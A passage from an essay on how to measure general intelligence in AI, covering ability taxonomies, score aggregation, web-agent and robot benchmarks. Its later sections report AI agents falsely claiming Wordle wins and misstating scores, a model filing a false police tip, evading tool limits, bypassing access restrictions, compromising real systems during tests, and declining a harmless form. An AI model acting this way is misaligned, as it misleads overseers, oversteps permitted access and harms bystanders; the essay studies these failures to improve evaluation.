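Each domain has several parts. The ten points for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, include four for induction, which means working out a rule from examples. Hendrycks and colleagues test this with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern. They keep two private sets of puzzles and give each set once in pictures and once in words. In each format, a machine gets no points if it scores below the human median, one if it scores between the median and the 90th percentile, and two if it scores higher.

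Full marks therefore require more than a typical adult can do. At most one person in ten would get all four points for induction. One way to earn the two points for science is to get the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for university credit. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 percent represents someone who has mastered every part of the test, not just someone with a degree. As a result, few people would meet this definition of AGI, although it sounds much more modest than Kurzweil's.

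They also left out movement and touch, because they wanted to measure mental abilities rather than the quality of a machine's sensors and motors. So a machine with a perfect score might still be unable to hold on to the rail of a moving bus.

### Where GPT-5 lost its points

GPT-5 lost 43 points, ten of them for long-term memory storage, in which it scored zero. Developers usually stop changing a model after training, so it cannot permanently learn anything from its users.

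Another 16 points were for seeing, hearing, and holding pictures and sounds in mind. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) describe results on MindCube, a test of how well a system remembers the layout of a space. GPT-5 scored 59.7 percent, much better than the older GPT-4o's 38.8 percent but below the human average. On a test of whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models of the time did only slightly better than chance.

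GPT-5 lost seven more points on speed because it was slow with images, sound and a mouse, though it was fast at reading, writing and arithmetic. It lost four for hallucination, or inventing facts. On SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions, it made up answers more than 30 percent of the time.

Khoja, who helped write the definition, expected ordinary engineering to close most of these gaps but thought lasting memory would need a breakthrough. He gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

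These forecasts are hard to check against newer models. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which was then a year old. In September AGI Society reviewed the evidence on GPT-6 Astra and noted that some proposed components of general intelligence had no direct results for that model. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it is good at working out rules it hasn't been told. But adaptation, the part of *A Definition of AGI* most like this task, is worth only one point in a hundred, while the same progress on lasting memory could add ten.

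### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind published a different division of the mind in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, based theirs on brain imaging, experiments and studies of patients as well as test scores. Eight of their ten faculties are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or movement
- attention
- learning
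- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing how well your own thinking is going and being able to correct it
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

Each faculty has parts. For example, memory includes prospective memory, and learning includes learning by watching others. Both are useful on the bus ride.

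Burnell and colleagues include control of a body among their faculties, while *A Definition of AGI* leaves it out. Burnell and colleagues do not treat speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, whereas *A Definition of AGI* gives it a tenth of the total score. Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing a whole system with its built-in tools, but if a system can look up historical dates online, its answers don't show that it remembers them.

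In a full test, the testers would first give the system a wide range of private tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. The tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them, and an independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results. The testers would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they would work out what percentage of these adults the system outperforms in each faculty.

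The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, with no overall score. A machine might do better than 95 percent of people at reasoning but better than only 20 percent at social cognition. Burnell and colleagues would expect this machine to struggle with at least some real-world situations. A machine that scored above the median in all ten would probably do well in many situations. Even a machine at the 99th percentile in all ten would need more scrutiny, because no sample includes everything that people can do.

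The profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Several of the faculties did not yet have good tests, so Google ran a contest in March and April 2026 to create some. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes entering two tests with a partner and winning the prize for executive functions.

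Some entrants have published scores. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry on metacognition, gave seven models 100 items each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 0.53, and a small open model from Google came last with 0.30. These scores rank the models against one another, but filling in the metacognition part of a model's profile would also require scores from a large sample of people on the same items.

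### Finding out why a machine fails

The best argument for testing abilities is that it can help explain failures. In 2025, models did worse than most people on the picture version of Raven's puzzles. According to Khoja and Hiscott, the leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the same problems as written descriptions, which put them above most people. The models could evidently do the reasoning but had trouble seeing the patterns. Knowing this is much more useful to a developer than a single low score, because poor reasoning and poor perception need different fixes.

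Another argument is that in a whole task, a machine's strength can hide a weakness. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions". A model with no lasting memory can seem to remember a long project if someone gives it all the earlier conversations to reread each time. This works for an afternoon but becomes slow and expensive over weeks. The memory tests prevent this by starting a new session and turning off outside tools. A single bus ride would not expose the weakness, because ninety minutes of notes easily fit into what a current model can read at once.

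However, a workaround is a fault only when it fails. People use diaries and shopping lists, and we don't count this against them. If a machine with a notebook could run errands for a year without forgetting anything important, its score of zero for memory storage would be a poor guide to how useful or general it was. A better test would let the machine use its notebook on a job that lasts a month.

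Tests of single abilities are also easy to practise for. Many of the pass marks in *A Definition of AGI* are scores on public sets of questions, which developers could use in training. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or using similar new ones, and they usually treat a good score on a public set as necessary rather than sufficient. Even so, someone could build a separate program for each of the ten domains, the same problem Goertzel and Wigmore saw in measuring partial progress.

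### Whether machine abilities divide the same way

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model describes how test scores vary among people. Testing one narrow ability in a person is informative because that ability usually goes with others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reported that language models' abilities are related too, but a model can have one ability and lack another that usually accompanies it in people. GPT-4 got full marks for writing, which includes writing a well-organised essay, and no marks for letters, which includes counting the letter *r* in "raspberry". An adult who could write the essay could almost certainly count the letters. Language models, however, receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so they do not process the spelling directly. The counting item therefore mostly tested how the software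 divides words in GPT-4's case, although it tests a child's progress in learning to read.

This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of evidence about people can show whether a score means the same thing for a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this. Tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict people's results on other mental tests well, but the researchers do not assume this holds for AI, so they give all ten domains equal weight.

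Researchers have also run factor analyses on AI models to see which abilities go together, but the scores can be incomplete. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gathered scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, and more than half of the 546 possible scores were missing. Older models have no scores on the newer benchmarks, and companies no longer report newer models' results on the older ones. Only 19 models had results for all five core benchmarks. A study of people might include thousands of participants who grew up separately, whereas these models came from seven organisations, and many are successive versions of the same product.

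Even complete data might not show that one ability helps with another. *A Definition of AGI* cites studies which found that many abilities of AI systems improve with the amount of computing used to train them, so a general factor among these systems might only reflect differences in that amount.

The theory doesn't settle how many domains to use either. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes only five from the same model.

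### Adding up the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten domains equally is a choice. If memory storage counted for 30 percent and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44 percent instead of 57. Equal weights also fit particular errands poorly. A bus ride depends heavily on planning and on remembering the layout of a place, but each of these abilities is worth only one point.

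Fourati objects to averaging at all, because a machine can make up for a complete lack of one ability by being excellent at others. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. For scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>,

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* gets smaller, low scores count for more. Two scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50, but *M*<sub>*p*</sub> is 30 as *p* approaches 0 (the geometric mean) and 18 when *p* is −1 (the harmonic mean). Fourati's final score is the average of *M*<sub>*p*</sub> over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 percent, and GPT-5 falls to 24 percent from 58, its total in an earlier version of the definition.

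The exact figures deserve some caution. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's result depends partly on the number chosen. The measure can also be too harsh. A blind adult with perfect scores in everything except vision would have an ordinary average of 90 but a geometric mean of zero, even though blind people plainly have general intelligence. How much a missing ability matters depends on whether the person or machine has another way to do the things that ability is used for, and no formula can work that out from the ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, which avoids the problem.

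### A trip with eight steps

Ability tests can also miss how well a machine puts its abilities together. Suppose a bus trip has eight steps: find the address on a map, choose a route, find the stop, board the right bus, pay, keep track of where the bus is, get off and walk to the door. A machine does each step correctly 95 percent of the time, which would look excellent on a list of test scores. If the steps are independent and one failure ruins the trip, the machine arrives

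0.95<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.66

or 66 percent of the time. It fails on about one trip in three.

Real travellers do better than this because they notice mistakes and correct them. Let *r* be the share of failed steps that the machine notices in time to try again, and suppose that it gets one more attempt, with the same 95 percent chance. Each step then succeeds with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × *r* × 0.95

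| Failures noticed in time | Success per step | Success per trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 66% |
| Half | 97.4% | 81% |
| Four in five | 98.8% | 91% |
| All | 99.75% | 98% |

Recovery can matter more than skill at the steps. A second machine that gets each step right only 90 percent of the time, but notices four failures in five, completes about 80 percent of its trips. That is 14 percentage points more than the first machine completes without recovery, although the second machine would score lower on a test of the separate steps. Recovery has limits, because a passenger who misses the last bus cannot try again and every wrong turn uses up some of the ninety minutes.

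Burnell and colleagues cover some of this under metacognition and executive functions, but solving a puzzle about noticing mistakes is different from noticing a mistake on a crowded bus. Shallice and Burgess's patients, for example, did well on tests but not on errands. Burnell and colleagues say that tests of faculties cannot replace trials of the actual job, and that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

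The steps of a real trip are not independent either. If all the machine's failures have one cause, such as an unfamiliar alphabet, they may all fall on the same trips, and the machine could arrive 95 percent of the time even without recovering from any of them. If no two failures fall on the same trip, it arrives only 60 percent of the time. The eight separate scores are compatible with any arrival rate between those two.

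This range lets testers detect poor coordination. They could measure each step alone and then send the machine on whole trips. If it did each step correctly 95 percent of the time alone but completed only 40 percent of the trips, at least one step must be going worse during the trips. For example, the machine might count stops perfectly when it has nothing else to do but lose count when an inspector asks to see its ticket.

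## Everyday tasks on a screen and with a body

Suppose a machine can plan a bus ride perfectly but has no body to board the bus with. A company that wanted a robot courier would say it had failed, but someone testing it for general intelligence would first have to decide whether general intelligence includes the use of a body. Researchers disagree about this, and the answer matters a lot at the moment because machines do much better at tasks on a screen than at physical tasks such as cooking.

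### The case for leaving bodies out

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

- Judge what a system can do, not how it does it.
- Count both generality and performance.
- Require cognitive tasks, and metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
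- Ask whether the system could do the tasks, whether or not anyone has put it to work.
- Choose realistic tasks that people value, even if they are hard to score.
- Describe levels on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

The levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. An "Emerging AGI", the level below these, is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at this level in September 2023.

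Under this scheme, the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general, but a system without it can still be an AGI. Morris and colleagues note that most definitions of AGI concern non-physical tasks, while the coffee test and a related task from Gary Marcus, working as a cook in an arbitrary kitchen, require a robot. They add that robots seem to lag behind other AI.

These are fairly weak reasons. The lag is a fact about current technology, and a definition that leaves out whatever machines do badly is easier to meet for that reason alone. The fifth principle is also in tension with the third, since many of the tasks people value most, such as cooking for a family or caring for a sick parent, are physical.

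Chen, Belkin and colleagues make a better argument by citing Stephen Hawking, and it applies to the bus ride. An adult paralysed from the neck down can cross a foreign city by telling a companion where to push the wheelchair. A machine that gets a traveller to the right address through spoken directions has done the same thing, so it would be odd to count the achievement for the person but not for the machine.

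Morris and colleagues say this separation may not work, because a system may need a body to acquire some of the knowledge that cognitive tasks require. If so, machines without bodies would make mistakes even when they only gave advice, and a test of advice could detect those mistakes without a robot.

### The case for including them

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued around 1990 that Turing's test, a typed conversation, covers only part of what people can do. In his Total Turing Test, the candidate must also deal with objects and people indistinguishably from a person, over a lifetime if necessary. He reasoned that we never judge other people by their words alone, and that words need some connection to the things they refer to. He thought a system that had only ever related the word "kerb" to other words would not know what a kerb was, however well it discussed kerbs.

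This second reason is weaker than it was. Current models take in photographs and video as well as text, so they can connect the word "kerb" with what a kerb looks like, though not with how it feels to step off one. But Harnad's first reason still applies to anyone who wants the test to cover the full range of human performance.

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposes two jobs as replacements for the Turing test. One is looking after an old man in his own home for ten or twenty years. The robot has to tell a used tissue on the floor from a sock, understand "the red thing over there" when the man can no longer remember the noun, and help him out of bed without hurting him. If it notices that his pyjamas are wet and he asks it not to tell his children, it has to decide whether to keep the secret.

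Much of this depends more on understanding people than on strength or balance. The robot needs to know who is in the house, what each relative has already heard, and when Rodney would benefit more from struggling with a task than from being helped. But the physical and social parts are hard to separate, because lifting a frail person safely depends on talking to them and guessing from their movements what they are about to do.

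Brooks's second job is for a planner that exists only as software. It has to design a hospital's dialysis ward, including the layout, equipment, staff and patients' experience, as though nobody had ever designed one before. Brooks calls both systems AGI agents, so he too accepts that something without a body could qualify. Few organisations could run either job as a test even once. The care robot's trial could last as long as some AI companies have existed, and nobody would know whether the planner's ward worked until after it opened.

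Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, go further by making a body one of five requirements for AGI, though it may be a virtual body in a simulated world. ("Tong" is the pronunciation of the Chinese character for "general".) The other requirements are an unlimited range of tasks, the ability to set tasks for oneself, values that match people's, and an understanding of cause and effect. They argue that no fixed number of tasks makes a system general, because if 100 are not enough, neither are 101. Their simulator is therefore meant to generate tasks without end.

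That argument would also show that heaps of sand don't exist, since one more grain never turns a few grains into a heap. Each additional task that a machine passes does add some evidence. They argue that AGI needs a body because it should serve society and therefore has to take part in human life, but an accountant who works entirely by email also serves society.

The requirement that a machine set its own tasks is more persuasive. Peng and colleagues imagine a household robot that comes across a crying baby, a hundred-dollar bill beside a spilled cup of coffee, or a small child who asks for sharp scissors. Nobody has told it what to do about any of these. An ordinary list of errands doesn't test this ability because every errand begins with an instruction. A judge could test it on the bus by having another passenger drop a wallet. The machine's errand is to reach the address, but most adults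 would pick up the wallet or call out.

A test of general intelligence should probably require the advising version of each errand and report the robot version separately. A machine that could only advise would then pass, and nobody could mistake its result for evidence that it can carry a suitcase.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but had great difficulty seeing and moving as well as a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so we do them without noticing how complicated they are. He thought abstract reasoning seems difficult mainly because it is so recent that we are still bad at it.

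If this is right, the parts of a currency exchange that travellers find hardest should be the easiest for a machine. It should be able to compare two commissions easily, but it might fail to pick up a coin from the counter. It should also perform much better on a screen than in a physical room.

### Questions that are easy for people

The best-known test of everyday assistance on a screen is GAIA, which Grégoire Mialon and colleagues introduced in *GAIA* (2023). It has 466 questions that most people can answer with some patience, a web browser and perhaps a spreadsheet. Each answer is a number, a few words or a short list, so a computer can check it. According to *AIOS* (2024), Level 1 questions take up to five steps, Level 2 questions take five to ten and need several tools, and Level 3 questions take longer sequences of steps.

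When GAIA came out, people scored far higher on it than machines did. The table combines early scores from *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) with the entry dated June 2026 on the *GAIA Leaderboard*.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| Search engine alone | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| CustomGPT.ai entry, June 2026 | 97.9% | 91.8% | 87.8% |

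The people were the annotators who checked the questions, so they were not a sample of ordinary adults. GPT-4's score is a generous estimate of its ability at the time, because the researchers chose suitable plugins by hand for each question.

The 2026 entry answered 93 percent of the questions correctly. It scored almost the same as the annotators on the two harder levels and higher than them on the easiest. It combines four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are both more than a year older than the best models of late 2026, so the questions are probably no longer a serious obstacle for any leading developer.

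The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because of how the leaderboard works. Entrants run their own systems unsupervised and submit a file of answers to 301 questions. The correct answers are secret, but entrants can read the questions. The entry's name ends in "v22", which suggests that the team had made many earlier versions, and a team that can see its score each time can keep whatever changes raise it.

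Researchers at Princeton University ran GAIA agents themselves, which removes this problem. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes 23 evaluations of 14 models on the 165 public questions, using two kinds of agent software. The *GAIA Benchmark* page lists the best result as 65 percent correct, from an agent that used Claude Opus 4. The software made a large difference, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring 56 percent in one kind and 37 percent in the other. The scores serve as a check on the method but don't measure current ability, because none of these models is newer than August 2025.

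GAIA also leaves out much of what people do online. Its questions do not require a system to upload a file or post a comment, so it tests whether a system can find information but not whether it can complete a task. For the bus ride, a system would have to name the right ticket but not buy it. Its successor, Gaia2, is closer to a real errand because the environment keeps changing while the system works, instructions can be unclear, and some tasks have deadlines. The *Gaia2 Leaderboard* notes that, at publication, stronger reasoning often made systems slower and less able to finish in time.

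### Simple games and false victories

In *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, asked AI agents to play games on the *New York Times* website, mainly Wordle. In Wordle, the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word, and after each attempt the tiles change colour to show which letters are right.

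The researchers mainly tested a version of Claude that could see the screen and control the mouse and keyboard. It played 63 daily puzzles between November 2024 and January 2025. During a game, the researchers helped only by recentring the screen so that the whole board was visible. Claude found the page, dealt with the privacy banners and clicked the right buttons, often trying again after a failed click, but it lost most of the games. It misread the colours, and when the website rejected a guess, it typed another without deleting the first.

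The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 the same puzzles as pictures of the board, without making them use a computer.

| System | Solved | Failed without claiming a win | Falsely claimed a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, using a computer | 17 | 4 | 42 |
| Claude, reading pictures | 34 | 13 | 16 |
| o1, reading pictures | 50 | 8 | 5 |

The researchers judged that o1 played about as well as a skilled person when they gave it the colours in words. When given pictures, it misread fewer than 2 percent of the letters, but these errors spoiled 13 games. A four-guess game has twenty tiles to read, so small errors add up, as they do over the eight steps of a bus trip. The result is an example of Moravec's paradox on a screen, since o1 could do the deduction but had trouble with the colours.

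Claude had mixed results in the other two games. It named 37 of the 52 people in a photo quiz, using hints for some of them. In two rounds of a history game, it put events in the right order, but the researchers had to tell it when the next event had appeared. After the first round, it said it had scored 20 points and made no errors, but its score was 16.

These models are two years old, and their failures don't show what current models can do. Newer models can finish much harder games, as the results on ARC-AGI-3 and *Portal* show. The last column of the table still matters, because a success rate alone would not reveal that Claude with a computer reported only four of its 46 failures.

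### Travel and shopping on websites

Two benchmarks come closer to testing whether an agent can book a trip or buy something. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on fifteen live websites, including searches for flights and hotels. WebArena has 812 tasks on private copies of websites, including a shop where an agent can place orders without spending money. In WebArena's own tests, people completed about 78 percent of the tasks.

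In July 2026, the best WebVoyager score on a list kept by Steel, which provides web browsers for AI agents, was 98.5 percent. A system built on DeepSeek V3.2 had the best WebArena score, 74.3 percent, which is close to the human score. That model was already out of date, and a stronger one might do better.

The two scores are hard to compare. WebVoyager's tasks mostly involve finding information, and judges often decide from screenshots whether the agent found it. WebArena checks whether the shop's records contain the right order, which is a more reliable test of a purchase. An agent that put the wrong size of shoe in the basket and announced success might fool a judge who saw only the last screen, but the right order would still be missing from the records.

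Neither benchmark requires an agent to spend real money, pass an identity check or argue with a company that refuses a refund. Both date from 2023 or early 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to practise on them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that within months, models now reach top scores on tests that designers had expected to last for years.

### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

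Robots are further behind, but they can now do some chores in unfamiliar homes. The American company Physical Intelligence tested its robot model π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. According to *π0.5* (2025), the robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The score is roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that puts away half the dishes gets about 50 percent. This is a good measure of progress, but it gives credit for chores that a householder would consider unfinished.

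*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) later showed what that model lacked. It compared π0.5 with two other systems on a real robot, using twelve tasks with five trials each. The movements were simple and similar throughout, and only the instructions changed.

| What the instruction requires | Example | π0.5 | TiPToP | Pigey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a named object | Put the eggplant on the plate | 95% | 80% | 100% |
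| General knowledge | Find the ingredient for ratatouille | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| A comparison | Find the smallest object | 0% | 95% | 100% |

π0.5 could move an eggplant when the instruction named it but never when it had to work out that an eggplant goes into ratatouille. Pigey, the system that the paper introduces, succeeded in all sixty trials. Five trials per task is a small number, though. A robot that failed one time in five would still succeed five times in a row about a third of the time.

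Handling small objects is much harder than choosing between them. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested robot programs in a simulator, before and after a round of improvement, on layouts that were new to them. The percentages are consistent with about 40 layouts per task.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 59.1% | 100% |
| Stack bowls | 0% | 86.4% |
| Deposit a coin | 28.6% | 64.3% |
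| Fold clothes | 40.9% | 59.1% |
| Make toast | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Plug in a charger | 11.4% | 22.7% |
| Insert a key | 0% | 18.2% |
| Put away a laptop and headphones | 0% | 0% |

A robot with these abilities could pour the coffee but might be unable to pay for the bus, since it would fumble the coin more than one time in three. Real life would probably be harder, because the simulator gave the programs depth images it had calculated, whereas real depth cameras have trouble with glass and shiny metal.

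So far, Moravec's observation holds up well for fine handling. In the same year that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a robot program made toast in only 29 percent of simulated kitchens. The observation holds less well for grasping and moving large objects, which robots now do quite reliably.

Moravec's explanation, that the skills themselves are more complicated, is more doubtful, because the gap may instead come from a shortage of data. Language models learned from a large part of everything people have written, and nothing comparable exists for movement. *RoboCasa365* (2026) presents one of the largest public collections for household robots, with just over 600 hours of human demonstrations and 1,600 hours of artificial ones. A toddler is awake for 600 hours in less than two months. If the shortage of data is the main cause, the gap could close quickly once companies have enough robots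 at work to record what they do. More data will help less if Moravec is right. The jump from 0 to 86 percent in stacking bowls fits the data explanation, while the toaster result fits Moravec's.

### Coffee and public transport

Much of the best-known evidence about household robots comes from demonstrations, which show that a robot did something at least once, rather than from tests, which fix the tasks and rules beforehand and count failures too. In January 2024, for example, the company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot putting a capsule into a coffee machine and pressing the button, after training on ten hours of human examples. The video shows one kind of coffee machine, which someone had placed in front of the robot, so it cannot show how often the robot would succeed in a stranger's kitchen.

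No robot is known to have passed the coffee test as Adams and colleagues specified it. The trials of π0.5 took place in unfamiliar homes but did not include making coffee, meeting a stranger at the door or a question about milk. Pouring liquid in every simulated layout covers only one step of the task. A convincing attempt would need at least twenty or thirty homes chosen by someone other than the robot's makers, and published results from all of them.

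The closest example for public transport is a commercial service in Shenzhen, China, where delivery robots began riding metro trains in July 2025 to restock convenience stores in the stations. This shows that a robot can get on and off a train among other passengers. But these robots serve known shops on a known network, so they do not have to find an unfamiliar address, learn a local custom or notice that they are on the wrong line. A robot that made a metro journey in Osaka with only an address and some cash would be much better evidence of general ability.

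### What real trials cost

Trials in real settings are slow. Wordle publishes one puzzle a day, so Perez-Cruz and Shin needed about two months to test 63 puzzles, though each game took only minutes. A legal dispute between OpenAI and the *New York Times* prevented them from testing OpenAI's agent on the same website, so they had to use a substitute. Real settings also change between trials. GPT-4's original GAIA score was hard to reproduce because plugins kept changing or disappearing from the store.

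The cost of testing agents on a screen is manageable. Princeton's 23 GAIA evaluations cost about $7,300 in computing. The most accurate agent cost $666 for 165 questions, or about $4 per question, while one that was almost as accurate cost 74 cents per question. Each evaluation was run only once, and running each ten times to measure how much the scores vary would cost about $73,000.

Testing robots takes people as well as computing. Someone has to put the dishes back on the counter after every attempt and stand by to stop the robot if it is about to hit something. This helps explain why Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in only three real homes, while RoboCasa365 has 365 tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens. Researchers usually compromise by running most trials in simulation, fewer in rooms built for testing, and a handful in real homes. Physical Intelligence used mock kitchens and bedrooms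 for its detailed comparisons and real homes as a final check.

Such a compromise works only if simulated trials predict results in real homes. To check, testers could choose ten tasks on which a robot's simulated scores vary widely and run the same ten in real homes. If the robot did badly at making toast and well at pouring in both settings, the simulator would be a reasonable substitute for those tasks. If the tasks ranked differently in real homes, the simulated scores would be weak evidence of how well the robot performs there.

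### Harm to bystanders

Real trials can also harm people who never agreed to take part. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's assignment was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages had a form for tips about the murder.

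The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Their statement said that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and investigators looking for answers.

The assignment resembles a good way to sample everyday tasks, because choosing web pages at random avoids a designer's habits and reaches pages that no list would include. But some of those pages are run by murder investigators, and a random sample will eventually include one. An adult with the same assignment would almost certainly have left that form alone.

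Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after it notified the police. The report sorts the incidents the company had found into four groups. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and, Fortune reports, said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

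Anthropic says most of these incidents were forms of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Travellers need persistence too. If the ticket machine is broken, they try the kiosk, and if they miss a stop, they walk back. A machine that never looked for another way would fail a large share of its errands. But it is hard to distinguish obstacles a traveller may work around, such as a broken ticket machine, from restrictions like a locked barrier. If a test rewards only arrival, developers who train for it will teach their machines to work around both.

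A test environment that seems closed may still be connected to the internet. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment online. Anyone who tests errands on copies of websites should check that the copies are cut off from the internet before the first trial.

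### Scoring conduct as well as completion

Peng and colleagues define a task by its starting and target states. For the bus ride, the target state might be that the traveller has reached the address. A machine that jumped the barrier, pushed past a passenger with a pram or used someone else's card would reach the same state as one that paid. The judge can add "fare paid" to the target, but nobody can list every way of behaving badly in advance. This is partly why Peng and colleagues want to test a machine's values separately.

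The simplest part of conduct to score is honesty about the result. Suppose agent A completes 90 errands out of 100 and falsely reports success on the other ten. Agent B completes 85 and says plainly that it could not do the other fifteen. If a completed errand is worth 1 point, an admitted failure nothing, and a false report costs *c* points, the scores are:

A: 90 − 10*c*

B: 85

B is better whenever a false report does more than half as much harm as a success does good. For a bus ride, the harm is usually greater than that, since a traveller who wrongly believes the ticket is valid may have to pay a fine. A would still rank first on an ordinary completion rate.

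Princeton's page *Benchmark: GAIA* proposes related measures for question-answering agents, including whether an agent gives the same answer on repeated runs and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. These measures are easy to add to an existing test because they use the same questions.

Harm to other people should not go into the same sum, because a machine could then offset a serious harm, such as filing a false police report, by completing enough ordinary tasks, such as delivering groceries. Testers would do better to fail any trial in which the machine breaks a serious rule, count smaller breaches separately, and publish both figures beside the completion rate. Scorers of the Multiple Errands Test, which is given to people, already count broken rules as well as unfinished tasks.

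Conduct scores are also flawed, because a machine can get a perfect one by doing nothing. When Perez-Cruz and Shin asked Claude to fill in a harmless Google form they had made themselves, it declined, apparently because such forms are meant for people. It harmed nobody, but it did not complete the task. A test therefore has to report completion and conduct together, and a machine should lose credit for refusing an errand that an ordinary adult would do without hesitation.

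The standard for conduct should also come from people, who sometimes cross against the light or travel without a ticket. Testers could send a group of adults on the same errands and record how often they broke a rule, misreported a result or gave up too soon. They could also include errands that nobody can complete honestly, such as buying a ticket from a closed office beside an unlocked till, to see how a machine behaves when it can't finish without breaking a rule. In this example, the machine should come back without a ticket and explain why.
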